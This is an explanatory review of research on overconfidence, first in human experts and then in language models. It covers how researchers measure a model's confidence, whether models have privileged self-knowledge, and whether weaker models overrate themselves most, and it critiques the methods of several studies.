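McKenzie and colleagues compared two groups, each expert on one topic and novice on the other. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals the same 40 questions. Half were about the university, such as what percentage of its students came from San Diego, and half were about the technology industry, such as IBM's total revenue. For each question, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. Because both groups answered both sets of questions, differences in age or education were unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

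On questions about percentages, the experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' ranges 41% of the time, and the researchers found no reliable effect of expertise. But the experts' estimates were better in that their ranges were narrower and had midpoints closer to the truth.

The two improvements cancel out. A range with midpoint m and width g contains the true value t if

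|t − m| ≤ g/2

An expert's interval contains the true value when its midpoint is off by no more than half the interval's width. If experts halve both their errors and the widths of their intervals, their hits and misses stay the same.

The correct answer to the question about students from San Diego was 24%. Suppose a novice gives a range of 30% to 60% and an expert gives 27% to 42%. The novice's midpoint of 45% is 21 points too high, and the range extends only 15 points on either side, so it misses the answer. The expert's midpoint of 34.5% is only 10.5 points too high, but the range is also narrower, extending 7.5 points on either side, so it misses too. The expert's range is much more useful, but someone who relies on the stated 90% confidence will be wrong just as often with either.

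People who know more have good reason to give narrower ranges. If the novices had been well calibrated, experts who halved both their errors and the widths of their ranges would have been well calibrated too. But the novices' ranges were far too narrow for what they knew, and the experts' ranges were too narrow by about the same proportion.

On questions about quantities, experts did have a higher hit rate than students, 43% against 36%. The difference was statistically reliable, but the experts were still far below 90%. Their midpoints were again closer to the truth, but their ranges were not narrower. McKenzie and colleagues' explanation, a guess made after seeing the data, is that students struggled to give wide enough ranges for the industry questions, where the true values averaged over 27 billion. They expect that the two groups will usually have similar hit rates.

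### Why experts give narrow ranges

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster argue that people who give estimates try to be informative as well as correct. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with a house that one person values at $480,000 to $520,000 and another at $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide range includes the price, but many people would still prefer the narrow one.

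Listeners can see immediately whether an expert's range is narrow enough to be useful, but they may have to wait years to learn whether it contained the right answer. Even then, one result is weak evidence about calibration, since a perfectly calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss one time in ten. Experts therefore get more encouragement to be precise than to be calibrated.

People seem to overestimate how often experts' ranges contain the true value. McKenzie and colleagues described the experiment to 136 other students and asked them to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges with better midpoints. They also expected the true value to fall within the experts' ranges about 75% of the time and the novices' 48% of the time. They were roughly right about the novices but greatly overestimated the experts. They also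 overestimated how well students like themselves would do on questions about their own university.

### Feeling like an expert

A sense of expertise can make people claim knowledge that nobody could have. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance and how familiar they were with 15 financial terms. The researchers had invented three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed more familiarity with the invented terms, and their actual knowledge did not explain this.

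In a further experiment, warning people that some of the terms were fictitious did not weaken the link between feeling knowledgeable and claiming to know made-up terms, which suggests that people were not just trying to impress the researchers. In another, researchers randomly chose some participants to take an easy geography quiz, which made them feel more knowledgeable about the subject. These participants were then more likely than others to claim that they had heard of American towns that do not exist. Because the choice was random, the feeling of expertise seems to have caused the false claims. People may judge whether a term is familiar partly by whether they think they are the kind of person who would know it.

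These participants felt like experts, but few of them were. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), by the same three researchers, examined actual knowledge. It combined many of their own studies and also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. People who knew more about a topic claimed less familiarity with invented terms from it, especially if they also thought of themselves as experts. The researchers describe this protective effect as modest.

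The 2024 result fits the dual-burden account, since knowledge helped people recognise what they did not know. Experts can be hard to predict because learning a subject usually increases both knowledge, which reduces false claims, and the feeling of being knowledgeable, which increases them.

### When experience makes people accurate

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that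 these conditions hold.

Short-term weather forecasting meets both conditions, because the atmosphere follows physical laws and forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. Long-range political forecasting doesn't meet the first, because the events depend on too many things nobody can foresee. Much of medicine is regular enough, but the feedback is poor. Fraundorf and colleagues point out that a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient may never find out, because the patient may recover anyway, go to another clinic or die.

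Kahneman and Klein were writing about accuracy. An unpredictable environment makes people inaccurate, but they are overconfident only if they fail to allow for it. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every coin toss is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can predict the result. A finance chief who cannot predict the stock market could look up how much it has varied in the past and give a very wide range. People seldom do this. In one experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 31 people were given extensive historical data and estimated 14 uncertain figures, such as a future consumer price index. For 11 of the 14, a range from the lowest past value to the highest would have contained the true value every time. Yet 42% of the true values fell outside ranges that people had been 98% sure of.

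### Knowing a subject and having a scored record

An expert can learn a great deal about a subject from years of experience and still not know how often she is right. To find out, she has to write down how sure she is of each judgement before she knows the outcome, and later check how many of her "90% sure" judgements were right.

Experts can learn the results of their predictions without getting better at judging their own accuracy. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention an expert who predicted the audiences for 175 films or double features over more than a year and learned the results as he went along. The ranges he thought had a 50% chance of being right contained the true figure only 37% of the time, and he showed signs of improvement only in the first few days. Amos Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1974 that this is likely because people do not naturally group events by the probability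 they assigned to them, so they cannot notice, for example, that only half of their near-certain predictions came true.

Memory is not a reliable record either. In 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events that happened and understated those they had given to events that did not. An expert who misremembers her forecasts this way will think they were more accurate than they were.

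A useful record also has to be long. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a forecaster who says 80% when she should say 70%, and 20% when she should say 35%. On a test of 100 questions, the chance that she would look perfectly calibrated could be as high as one half. An expert who makes a few important predictions a year may not make enough of them in her career to learn much about her accuracy.

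People can improve quite quickly with scored feedback. In 1958, Adams and Adams asked people to judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Fourteen participants saw their calibration curves after each of five sessions, and the average gap between their confidence and accuracy fell by 48%. Six others saw only how often they had used each level of confidence, and their gap grew by 36%. The groups were small, but later studies also found that training helps. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* concludes that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overestimation, overplacement and overprecision, but that people rarely get such feedback in life.

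In a 1962 study, Stuart Oskamp separated the effects of learning a subject from those of learning about one's own accuracy. Undergraduates, trainee clinicians and experienced clinical psychologists looked at 200 personality profiles of male hospital patients and judged whether each had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were generally overconfident, but underconfident on the easy profiles. Half the undergraduates then learned four simple rules for reading the profiles and found out which of their answers were right. The other half saw their calibration curves and discussed how to improve them.

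| Training | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the profiles | 67% → 73% | 78% → 78% | 0.17 → 0.10 |
| Calibration | 68% → 68% | 78% → 74% | 0.15 → 0.11 |

Both kinds of training improved calibration. The students who learned the rules became more accurate while their stated confidence stayed the same, and the others lowered their stated confidence. Learning a subject can therefore correct overconfidence, but only if confidence does not rise along with accuracy. In the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, the experts knew more but also gave narrower ranges on the percentage questions, so their calibration was little better.

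Some experts learn from their misses, but too slowly. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Graham, Harvey and Payne tracked finance chiefs' forecasts of the market's return over time. The finance chiefs gave wider ranges after a return fell outside their previous range, but they were so sure of their initial beliefs that their ranges stayed too narrow.

A person who relies on an expert could record how often the expert is right and adjust the expert's stated confidence to match. If an adviser's 90% ranges contain the true value only 45% of the time, she can widen them. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that an adviser who suspects this may start to answer differently. The psychologist Jon Baron doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently, but thinks some psychological techniques might help a lot (*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability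 ranges*, a 2025 post on Andrew Gelman's blog).

Experts who are well calibrated on one task may be poorly calibrated on another. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that the benefits of training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Even weather forecasters can lose their advantage in calibration. In a 1971 study, 28 participants assigned probabilities to ranges of temperature over the next few days and of total rainfall over the next five. Lichtenstein and colleagues, who count the participants as weather forecasters, estimate that about 30% of the outcomes fell outside their 98% ranges. Judging how far to trust an expert's confidence therefore requires a record of that expert's similar judgements.

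## Where a language model's confidence comes from and whether it describes the model itself

A forecaster can judge how far to trust herself by checking how her earlier forecasts turned out. A language model usually has no such record, yet it can produce a confidence estimate for almost any question. Researchers obtain these estimates in four main ways. They read the probabilities the model assigns to words, check how often its repeated answers agree, train a predictor on its internal activity, or ask it how confident it is. The results can differ for the same answer because each method measures something different.

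### Token probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. When it must answer a question with lettered options by giving a letter, the probabilities of the letters serve as its confidence in each option. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests. Calibration got worse when the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even their largest model was biased against choosing.

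This kind of confidence comes from answering the question, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones unless the model has some ability to answer. A model that knows nothing about a subject can still have calibrated confidence if it gives each of four options a probability of 25%.

The probability of an answer to an open question also depends on its wording. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model divides probability between them. Kadavath and colleagues therefore showed the model a question with one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. On tasks that included trivia, arithmetic and programming, answers that their largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The ratings were poorly calibrated unless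 the prompt included worked examples.

Whether an answer is true is a question about the world. For example, any model that knows who the first president was can judge a proposed answer, whoever wrote it. A model might even be able to judge an answer it could not have found, if checking the answer is easier than finding it.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so asking the same question several times can produce different answers. The share of answers that agree can serve as a measure of confidence. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, and at one it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

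In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who doesn't know his birthday can still tell from the differing dates that the model was guessing, so disagreement between answers can reveal a model's ignorance even when the model is unable to answer the question.

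Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree cannot reveal a mistake that it makes every time. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, so at least five of its answers agreed on a wrong number. People who trust a wrong rule for compound interest would likewise get the same wrong result each time they checked.

Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them. This improved its judgements considerably for short answers but less for programs and worked mathematics, where two correct solutions can look different.

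### A trained readout of the model's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, which compute long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for many questions, note which questions the model answers correctly, and train a classifier to predict success from the activations. The classifier can then use the activations for a new question to estimate the probability that the model will get it right, before the model has written anything.

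Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model can tell that it knows an answer. They had the model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times, then trained it, with an added readout, to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. On new trivia questions, the readout separated those the model could usually answer from the others with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model had an 18% chance of being right, according to the readout. This rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article containing the answer.

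The readout worked less well on most tasks it wasn't trained on. The table compares a readout trained on trivia alone with one trained on the first four tasks. Neither was trained on the maths word problems.

| Task | Area after training on trivia | Area after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
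| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A readout can learn to predict whether a model will answer correctly from a record of past successes and failures, as long as the model's activations differ between the two. The readout doesn't need to be able to answer the questions itself. It could learn that questions about obscure people usually get wrong answers, which is true of most models and most people.

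### Verbalized confidence and the scale it uses

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tried asking for a percentage in steps of ten, but saw no large benefit in early experiments and used the trained readout instead. Verbalized confidence has since become common, partly because many companies sell access to their models without revealing activations or full token probabilities. Newer models also often write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning largely settles what the answer will be. The probability of the final token is then a weaker measure of how uncertain the model was at the start.

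A language model generates its stated confidence as text, just as it generates its answer. That confidence may depend on the same evidence as the answer, but it may also reflect which numbers usually follow a request for confidence. A model can therefore state a confidence number even when it has no ability to answer the question.

Dai and Wang (2026) found signs of such habits in *Beyond 0–100*. They gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of all its ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

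Dai and Wang then changed the scale. The models' accuracy stayed about the same, but the change affected how informative their ratings were. The table shows metacognitive efficiency for four of the models.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
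| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

All six models did better with a scale of 0 to 20 than with the usual 0 to 100. When the scale started at 60, they kept choosing numbers near the top instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range.

The efficiency figures need some caution. Dai and Wang count a rating as high if it lies above a fixed cut-off, such as 90% of the way up the scale, and their formula for meta-d′ compares how often right and wrong answers receive high ratings. This looks like the simple calculation that Fleming and Lau warn against. The cut-off also falls at a different rating on each scale. With a 90% cut-off, a rating of 95 counts as high on the 0–100 scale but not on the 60–100 scale, where it is only 35/40, or 87.5%, of the way up. A model that kept giving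 95 would therefore be reclassified from high to low confidence even if its accuracy stayed the same. The area under the ROC curve needs no cut-off and would be a safer basis for comparing scales. The clustering on a few round numbers does not depend on this calculation and is enough to show that a stated 95% should not be taken literally.

### How training shapes confidence

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a certain phrase continues with "Monday" 70% of the time and with "Tuesday" 30% of the time, and that the model gives "Monday" a probability of p. Its average penalty is

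−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The average penalty is lowest when p is 0.7, where it is 0.61. A model that gave "Monday" 90% would have an average penalty of 0.76. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. If a model gives a group of likely responses too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its penalty, so a well-trained model should not keep them that high. This guarantees less than full calibration, but OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage.

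The frequencies a language model learns come from its training text, which may repeat a myth more often than the truth. A calibrated model can also give false answers. If it has never seen someone's birthday, it should spread its probability over the whole year, but any date it then picks will almost certainly be wrong.

Developers later train the model to write responses that people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so this training can reward sounding sure. GPT-4's probabilities were less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for its responses.

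Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in their own models after preference training, but they could largely correct it on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5. A higher temperature brings the probabilities of the options closer together. With two options, a confidence of 99% becomes 86%, and 95% becomes 76%. The ranking of such answers by confidence stays the same, so the correction cannot make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Since the correction worked, the training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature cannot repair.

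Developers also compare models on tests that mark each answer right or wrong. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing is always at least as good as admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability c of being right, answering earns on average

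c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a mistake is nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

Right-or-wrong marking helps explain why models guess, but it is a weaker explanation for why they would overstate their confidence, since a student who guesses in an exam can still know that she is guessing. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, by Moran and Whiting (2026), conjectures that rewarding models only for correct final answers may also make their stated confidence less accurate, because hedging earns nothing while confident guesses sometimes succeed. Some researchers are already trying to counter this by rewarding calibrated confidence as well.

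### This model or any model

A model that gives a confidence of 30% for a question about a minor medieval poet may have detected that it cannot recall the poet, or it may have learned that questions about such poets are hard. Either kind of confidence would warn a user about hard questions, which may be enough for someone who uses only one model. But confidence based on general difficulty cannot show which of two models to use, or reveal a gap in knowledge that only this model has.

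Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size and design that were trained on different text. They compared the models' readouts on 650 trivia questions that only model A got right and 826 that only model B got right. Model A's readout averaged 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's readout averaged 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. The readouts therefore contained a little information about the particular model.

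*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found no advantage for a model predicting its own correctness. The researchers trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always expected success would have done equally well. When both models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues think this is because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

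In a much broader test, Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They compared the replies with the models' results. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes.

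Moran and Whiting's main measure, pairwise calibration, compares two models on the same questions. If model A's self-assessment is that it can answer a question and model B's is that it can't, A should do better than B more often than the reverse. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if it is perfect. The average over all pairs was 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions, and 0.025 on one of the two mathematics tests. Even these small relationships disappeared when they compared only models with similar accuracy.

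They also checked what pairwise calibration would look like if each model's self-knowledge were specific to that model. They paired one model's confidence and result on a question with another model's confidence and result on a different question. This left each model as good as before at telling its successes from its failures. On SQuAD, τ was clearly higher in these shuffled pairs than in the real ones. Most of what the models' confidence captured was therefore common to all of them, and it cancelled out when they were compared on the same question.

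The other mathematics test seemed to be an exception, with an average τ of 0.072. The relationship came from pairs in which only one model had been specially trained in step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers asked the reasoning models whether they could solve a problem, the models often solved it first and then reported how they had done. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, because they are looking for a model's ability to judge itself without doing the task. A trial run is a good way for a user to find out whether a model can do a task, but it saves no work and may be impossible when the task takes hours.

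Moran and Whiting also took a typical model for each test and asked it the same confidence question 20 times. The table shows how well three predictors separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve. The last predictor is a simple classifier based on counts of features, such as "maybe" and "wait", in the question and in the reasoning the model wrote while judging its confidence.

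| Test | Model | Its own confidence | All models' average confidence | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Facts (SQuAD) | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
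| Facts (SQuAD) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The average of all the models' confidence predicted a model's success about as well as its own confidence did, or better. The model could still have private information about itself, because averaging many judgements cancels out their individual errors. The classifier's results on law and general knowledge suggest that models sometimes write signs of uncertainty that their final yes-or-no answers don't reflect.

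The study's main limitation is that its pairwise comparisons use a single yes or no from each model. If one model is 55% sure and another is 95% sure, both will probably say yes, so the comparison does not capture that difference. The results are good evidence that such answers do not help to choose between models, but weaker evidence that the models contain no information about themselves.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

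In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) tested other kinds of self-knowledge in 15 models. A language model cannot run a copy of itself to see what it would do, so it has to estimate. The researchers compared the models' scores on three tasks with the 50% expected from random guessing.

In the first task, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it predicted which of several words had been on its list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. Most of the words were not on the lists, so always answering "no" would also have beaten 50%. In the second task, models predicted whether they would answer or refuse about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32%. Most models consistently erred by expecting to refuse requests that they then answered.

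In the third task, the closest to judging competence, models ranked groups of four exam questions by how hard they would find them. Larger models put about 70% of the pairs of questions in the right order and smaller ones about 60%. Models trained to reason did no better than comparable models without this training (68.3% against 68.7%), even though they answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%).

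The ranking is weaker evidence about competence than it seems. Ezra and colleagues counted a question the model got wrong as harder than one it got right. When the model got both right, they counted the one that took more tokens to answer as harder. A model that gets 88% of the questions right, with its mistakes spread evenly, will get both right in about 78% of pairs, so the test mostly measures whether models can predict which of their answers will be longer. It also does not check whether another model could have predicted the order equally well.

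### The evidence for privileged access

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders do not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that people usually know whether they are hungry without watching themselves eat. To show that a language model has privileged access, researchers need a report about the model that an outsider could not have produced from the same text.

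Some apparent cases fail this test. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. But when researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting. It seems to have judged the style of the sentence, which any reader could do. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than they judged other models' temperatures.

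The evidence that models can describe themselves is stronger when they predict their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. That is hard to explain unless the first model used information that its behaviour did not reveal. However, the advantage was often limited to simple tasks and did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar ones. In a study by Song and colleagues, models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

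Another approach is to change a model's internal state and test whether it reports the change. Lindsey added a pattern of activations representing a concept, such as writing in capital letters, while a model was processing an ordinary request. Nothing in the text revealed the change, so a correct report had to depend on the activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested how well three smaller models could locate a concept injected in this way. Gemma-3-12B found the right position 84% of the time for concepts the paper labels introspective, compared with 18% for other concepts. Removing the ten components ranked most important reduced the 84% to 14%. This is evidence that some reports depend on specific parts of the model. But detecting a planted pattern is a very different task from judging whether an answer to a legal question is right.

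In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained readouts to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's activations for the same question. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a readout could predict one model's success from signs of the other's. In their data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

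They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions than another model's. In a comparison of four models on two sets of factual questions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.015 to 0.034 higher. There was no advantage on maths problems. Ashuach and colleagues argue that this is because models differ in which facts they can retrieve from memory, while the difficulty of a maths problem is visible in the problem itself. In line with this, the advantage on factual questions was absent in the earliest layers and grew in later ones.

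This is good evidence that models contain some information about their own factual knowledge, but that information would be of little practical use. The published differences imply that on trivia questions where the models disagreed, a classifier trained on Gemma-2-9B's own activations had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.53, barely better than chance, compared with 0.50 for the best classifier without access to those activations. Since the information was extracted by a trained classifier, the model itself may not be able to use it when someone asks how sure it is.

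*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. This is compatible with Moran and Whiting's result, because a model could have a weak internal signal about itself that its stated confidence does not reflect.

### Learning about oneself without a past

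People remember at least some of their past successes and failures, even if they often learn little from them. Xiao and colleagues point out that language models generally have no built-in way to track their past performance. A model that has repeatedly failed at one kind of task will start the next such task with no record of those failures unless someone supplies one.

A model may still have learned something about its abilities in training. Its training text may describe what language models are good and bad at, but much of that text will be about older models. Rewards can also teach it to hedge on the kinds of questions it often got wrong. Kadavath and colleagues deliberately taught a model about its abilities by using its 30 attempts at each question to train the readout to estimate what it knew. What a model learns in these ways can go out of date if further training changes its abilities.

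A person rereading her own essay knows that she wrote it. But Kadavath and colleagues note that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote the text it is reading. It may therefore judge its own earlier answer the same way it judges a stranger's.

A language model can judge another model's answers better when it sees that model's record. Xiao and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to judge another model's answers and showed it five similar questions with that model's earlier answers and whether they were right. The examples raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.83 to 0.86 for answers by Llama 3.1-8B and from 0.73 to 0.80 for those by Gemma3-27B. A smaller judge did slightly worse with the examples.

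A model can also learn to predict correctness from other models' records of successes and failures. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on the records of eight models. On a broad set of exam questions, it was then far better than Llama3-70B's own confidence at predicting whether that much larger model had answered correctly, with an area under the curve 0.265 higher.

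## Whether weaker language models overrate themselves most

A language model's stated confidence seems to depend mostly on how hard a question is for models in general. If so, a weak model and a strong one will state similar confidence on the same test, and the weak one will overrate itself more because it gets fewer answers right. Language models would then show the Dunning-Kruger pattern even if the weak ones were just as good as the strong ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Several studies have found the pattern, but few can show whether weaker models are also worse at recognizing which of their answers are wrong.

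### Confident mistakes in 2023

Singh, Devkota and colleagues (2023), in *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 40 questions on common misconceptions, mathematics and logical reasoning. The models rated their confidence before and after answering. GPT-4 was highly confident (a rating above 7) about all 40 questions and got 15 wrong. Singh and colleagues saw a resemblance to the Dunning-Kruger effect but cautioned that their results were not definitive evidence of it.

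A Dunning-Kruger pattern means that weak performers overrate themselves more than strong ones, so confident mistakes alone are not enough to show it. GPT-4 was one of the strongest models in the study, and the version of Meta's LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) was weaker. After answering, the LLaMA model was highly confident about 33 of its answers, but only 8 of those were right. Both models were confident almost every time, so LLaMA overrated itself more mainly because it got fewer answers right.

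Anthropic's Claude 2 used the scale differently. After answering, it gave high ratings to 18 answers, 14 of them right, and low ratings to another 14, all of them wrong. It got fewer questions right than GPT-4, but its ratings were far more useful for finding mistakes. With only 40 questions, the difference in ratings may just mean that Claude 2 recognised that advanced mathematics and legal reasoning were hard for it. Even so, a model's accuracy was a poor guide to how informative its confidence was.

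### Six models and 37 programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models, from the small Mistral 7B to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Most languages had 1,000 questions, and the rare language Ceylon had 90. The researchers checked whether the weaker models overrated themselves most, and whether each model overrated itself most in the languages it knew least.

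The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For *absolute confidence*, a model gave a number from 0 to 1 with each answer. For *relative confidence*, it compared two questions at a time and chose the one it was more confident of answering. The researchers treated each choice as a match won by the chosen question, then scored the questions using methods for ranking players, including the Elo system from chess.

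The Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared both across models and across programming languages. Mistral and Microsoft's Phi-3 were much less accurate than their confidence suggested, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. GPT-4o was most overconfident in languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and was well calibrated or underconfident in Python and JavaScript.

The relative scores are poor evidence that weaker models overrate themselves most, because the Elo method cannot show whether a model is too confident overall. When one question gains points, another loses the same number, so the scores cannot all rise together. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. A model's average score will therefore tend to fall somewhere in the middle, whether the model gets 30% or 90% of the questions right. Subtracting accuracy from that average makes weak models look overconfident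 and strong ones underconfident, however well they judge their own answers.

Another problem is that the paper's main correlations relate accuracy to the difference between absolute and relative confidence, not between confidence and accuracy. The correlation is also positive, at 0.775, so this difference was larger where performance was better. The researchers conclude that absolute confidence becomes less reliable as performance improves, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that weak performers overrate themselves most. They used the same measure when they varied the models' assigned personas, reworded the prompts or trained models on particular languages, so those tests do not add independent support.

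The figures for the comparison between models are probably a copying error, because they match those for the comparison between languages to the last digit of the p-values. A p-value is the chance of finding a correlation at least this strong if there were no relationship. The published value, about 2 in 100 million, fits a correlation across 37 languages. With only six models, the same correlation would give a p-value of about 7%.

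The graphs of absolute confidence are more convincing. The researchers used the same answers to measure skill and overconfidence, but bad luck on the questions cannot explain much of the pattern. Luck typically moves a model's accuracy by less than two percentage points on 1,000 questions and by about five on 90. However, a model whose confidence hardly changed from one language to the next would produce the same graph. The researchers leave open whether the pattern in models is purely statistical.

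### Three models with the same habits

Suppose three models take the same test. Model A gets 30% of the answers right, B gets 60% and C gets 90%. Each model states 99% confidence in seven in ten of its right answers and three in ten of its wrong answers, and 66% confidence in the rest.

| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
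| A | 30% | 80% | +50 | 0.70 |
| B | 60% | 84% | +24 | 0.70 |
| C | 90% | 88% | −2 | 0.70 |

The weakest model overrates itself by 50 points and the strongest, C, underrates itself slightly, as in the graph from the 1999 study. But the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well. C's average confidence is a little higher only because it has more right answers, which get the high rating more often. Average confidence therefore barely rises with accuracy, the same pattern that critics of the 1999 study described in people.

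Model A is overconfident, and a user who believed its ratings would make bad decisions, but a user with a record of its past answers could correct for this. Answers that A rates at 99% are right half the time, and answers that it rates at 66% are right about 16% of the time. If A could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones, both groups would be right 30% of the time, and no correction could help the user find the right answers.

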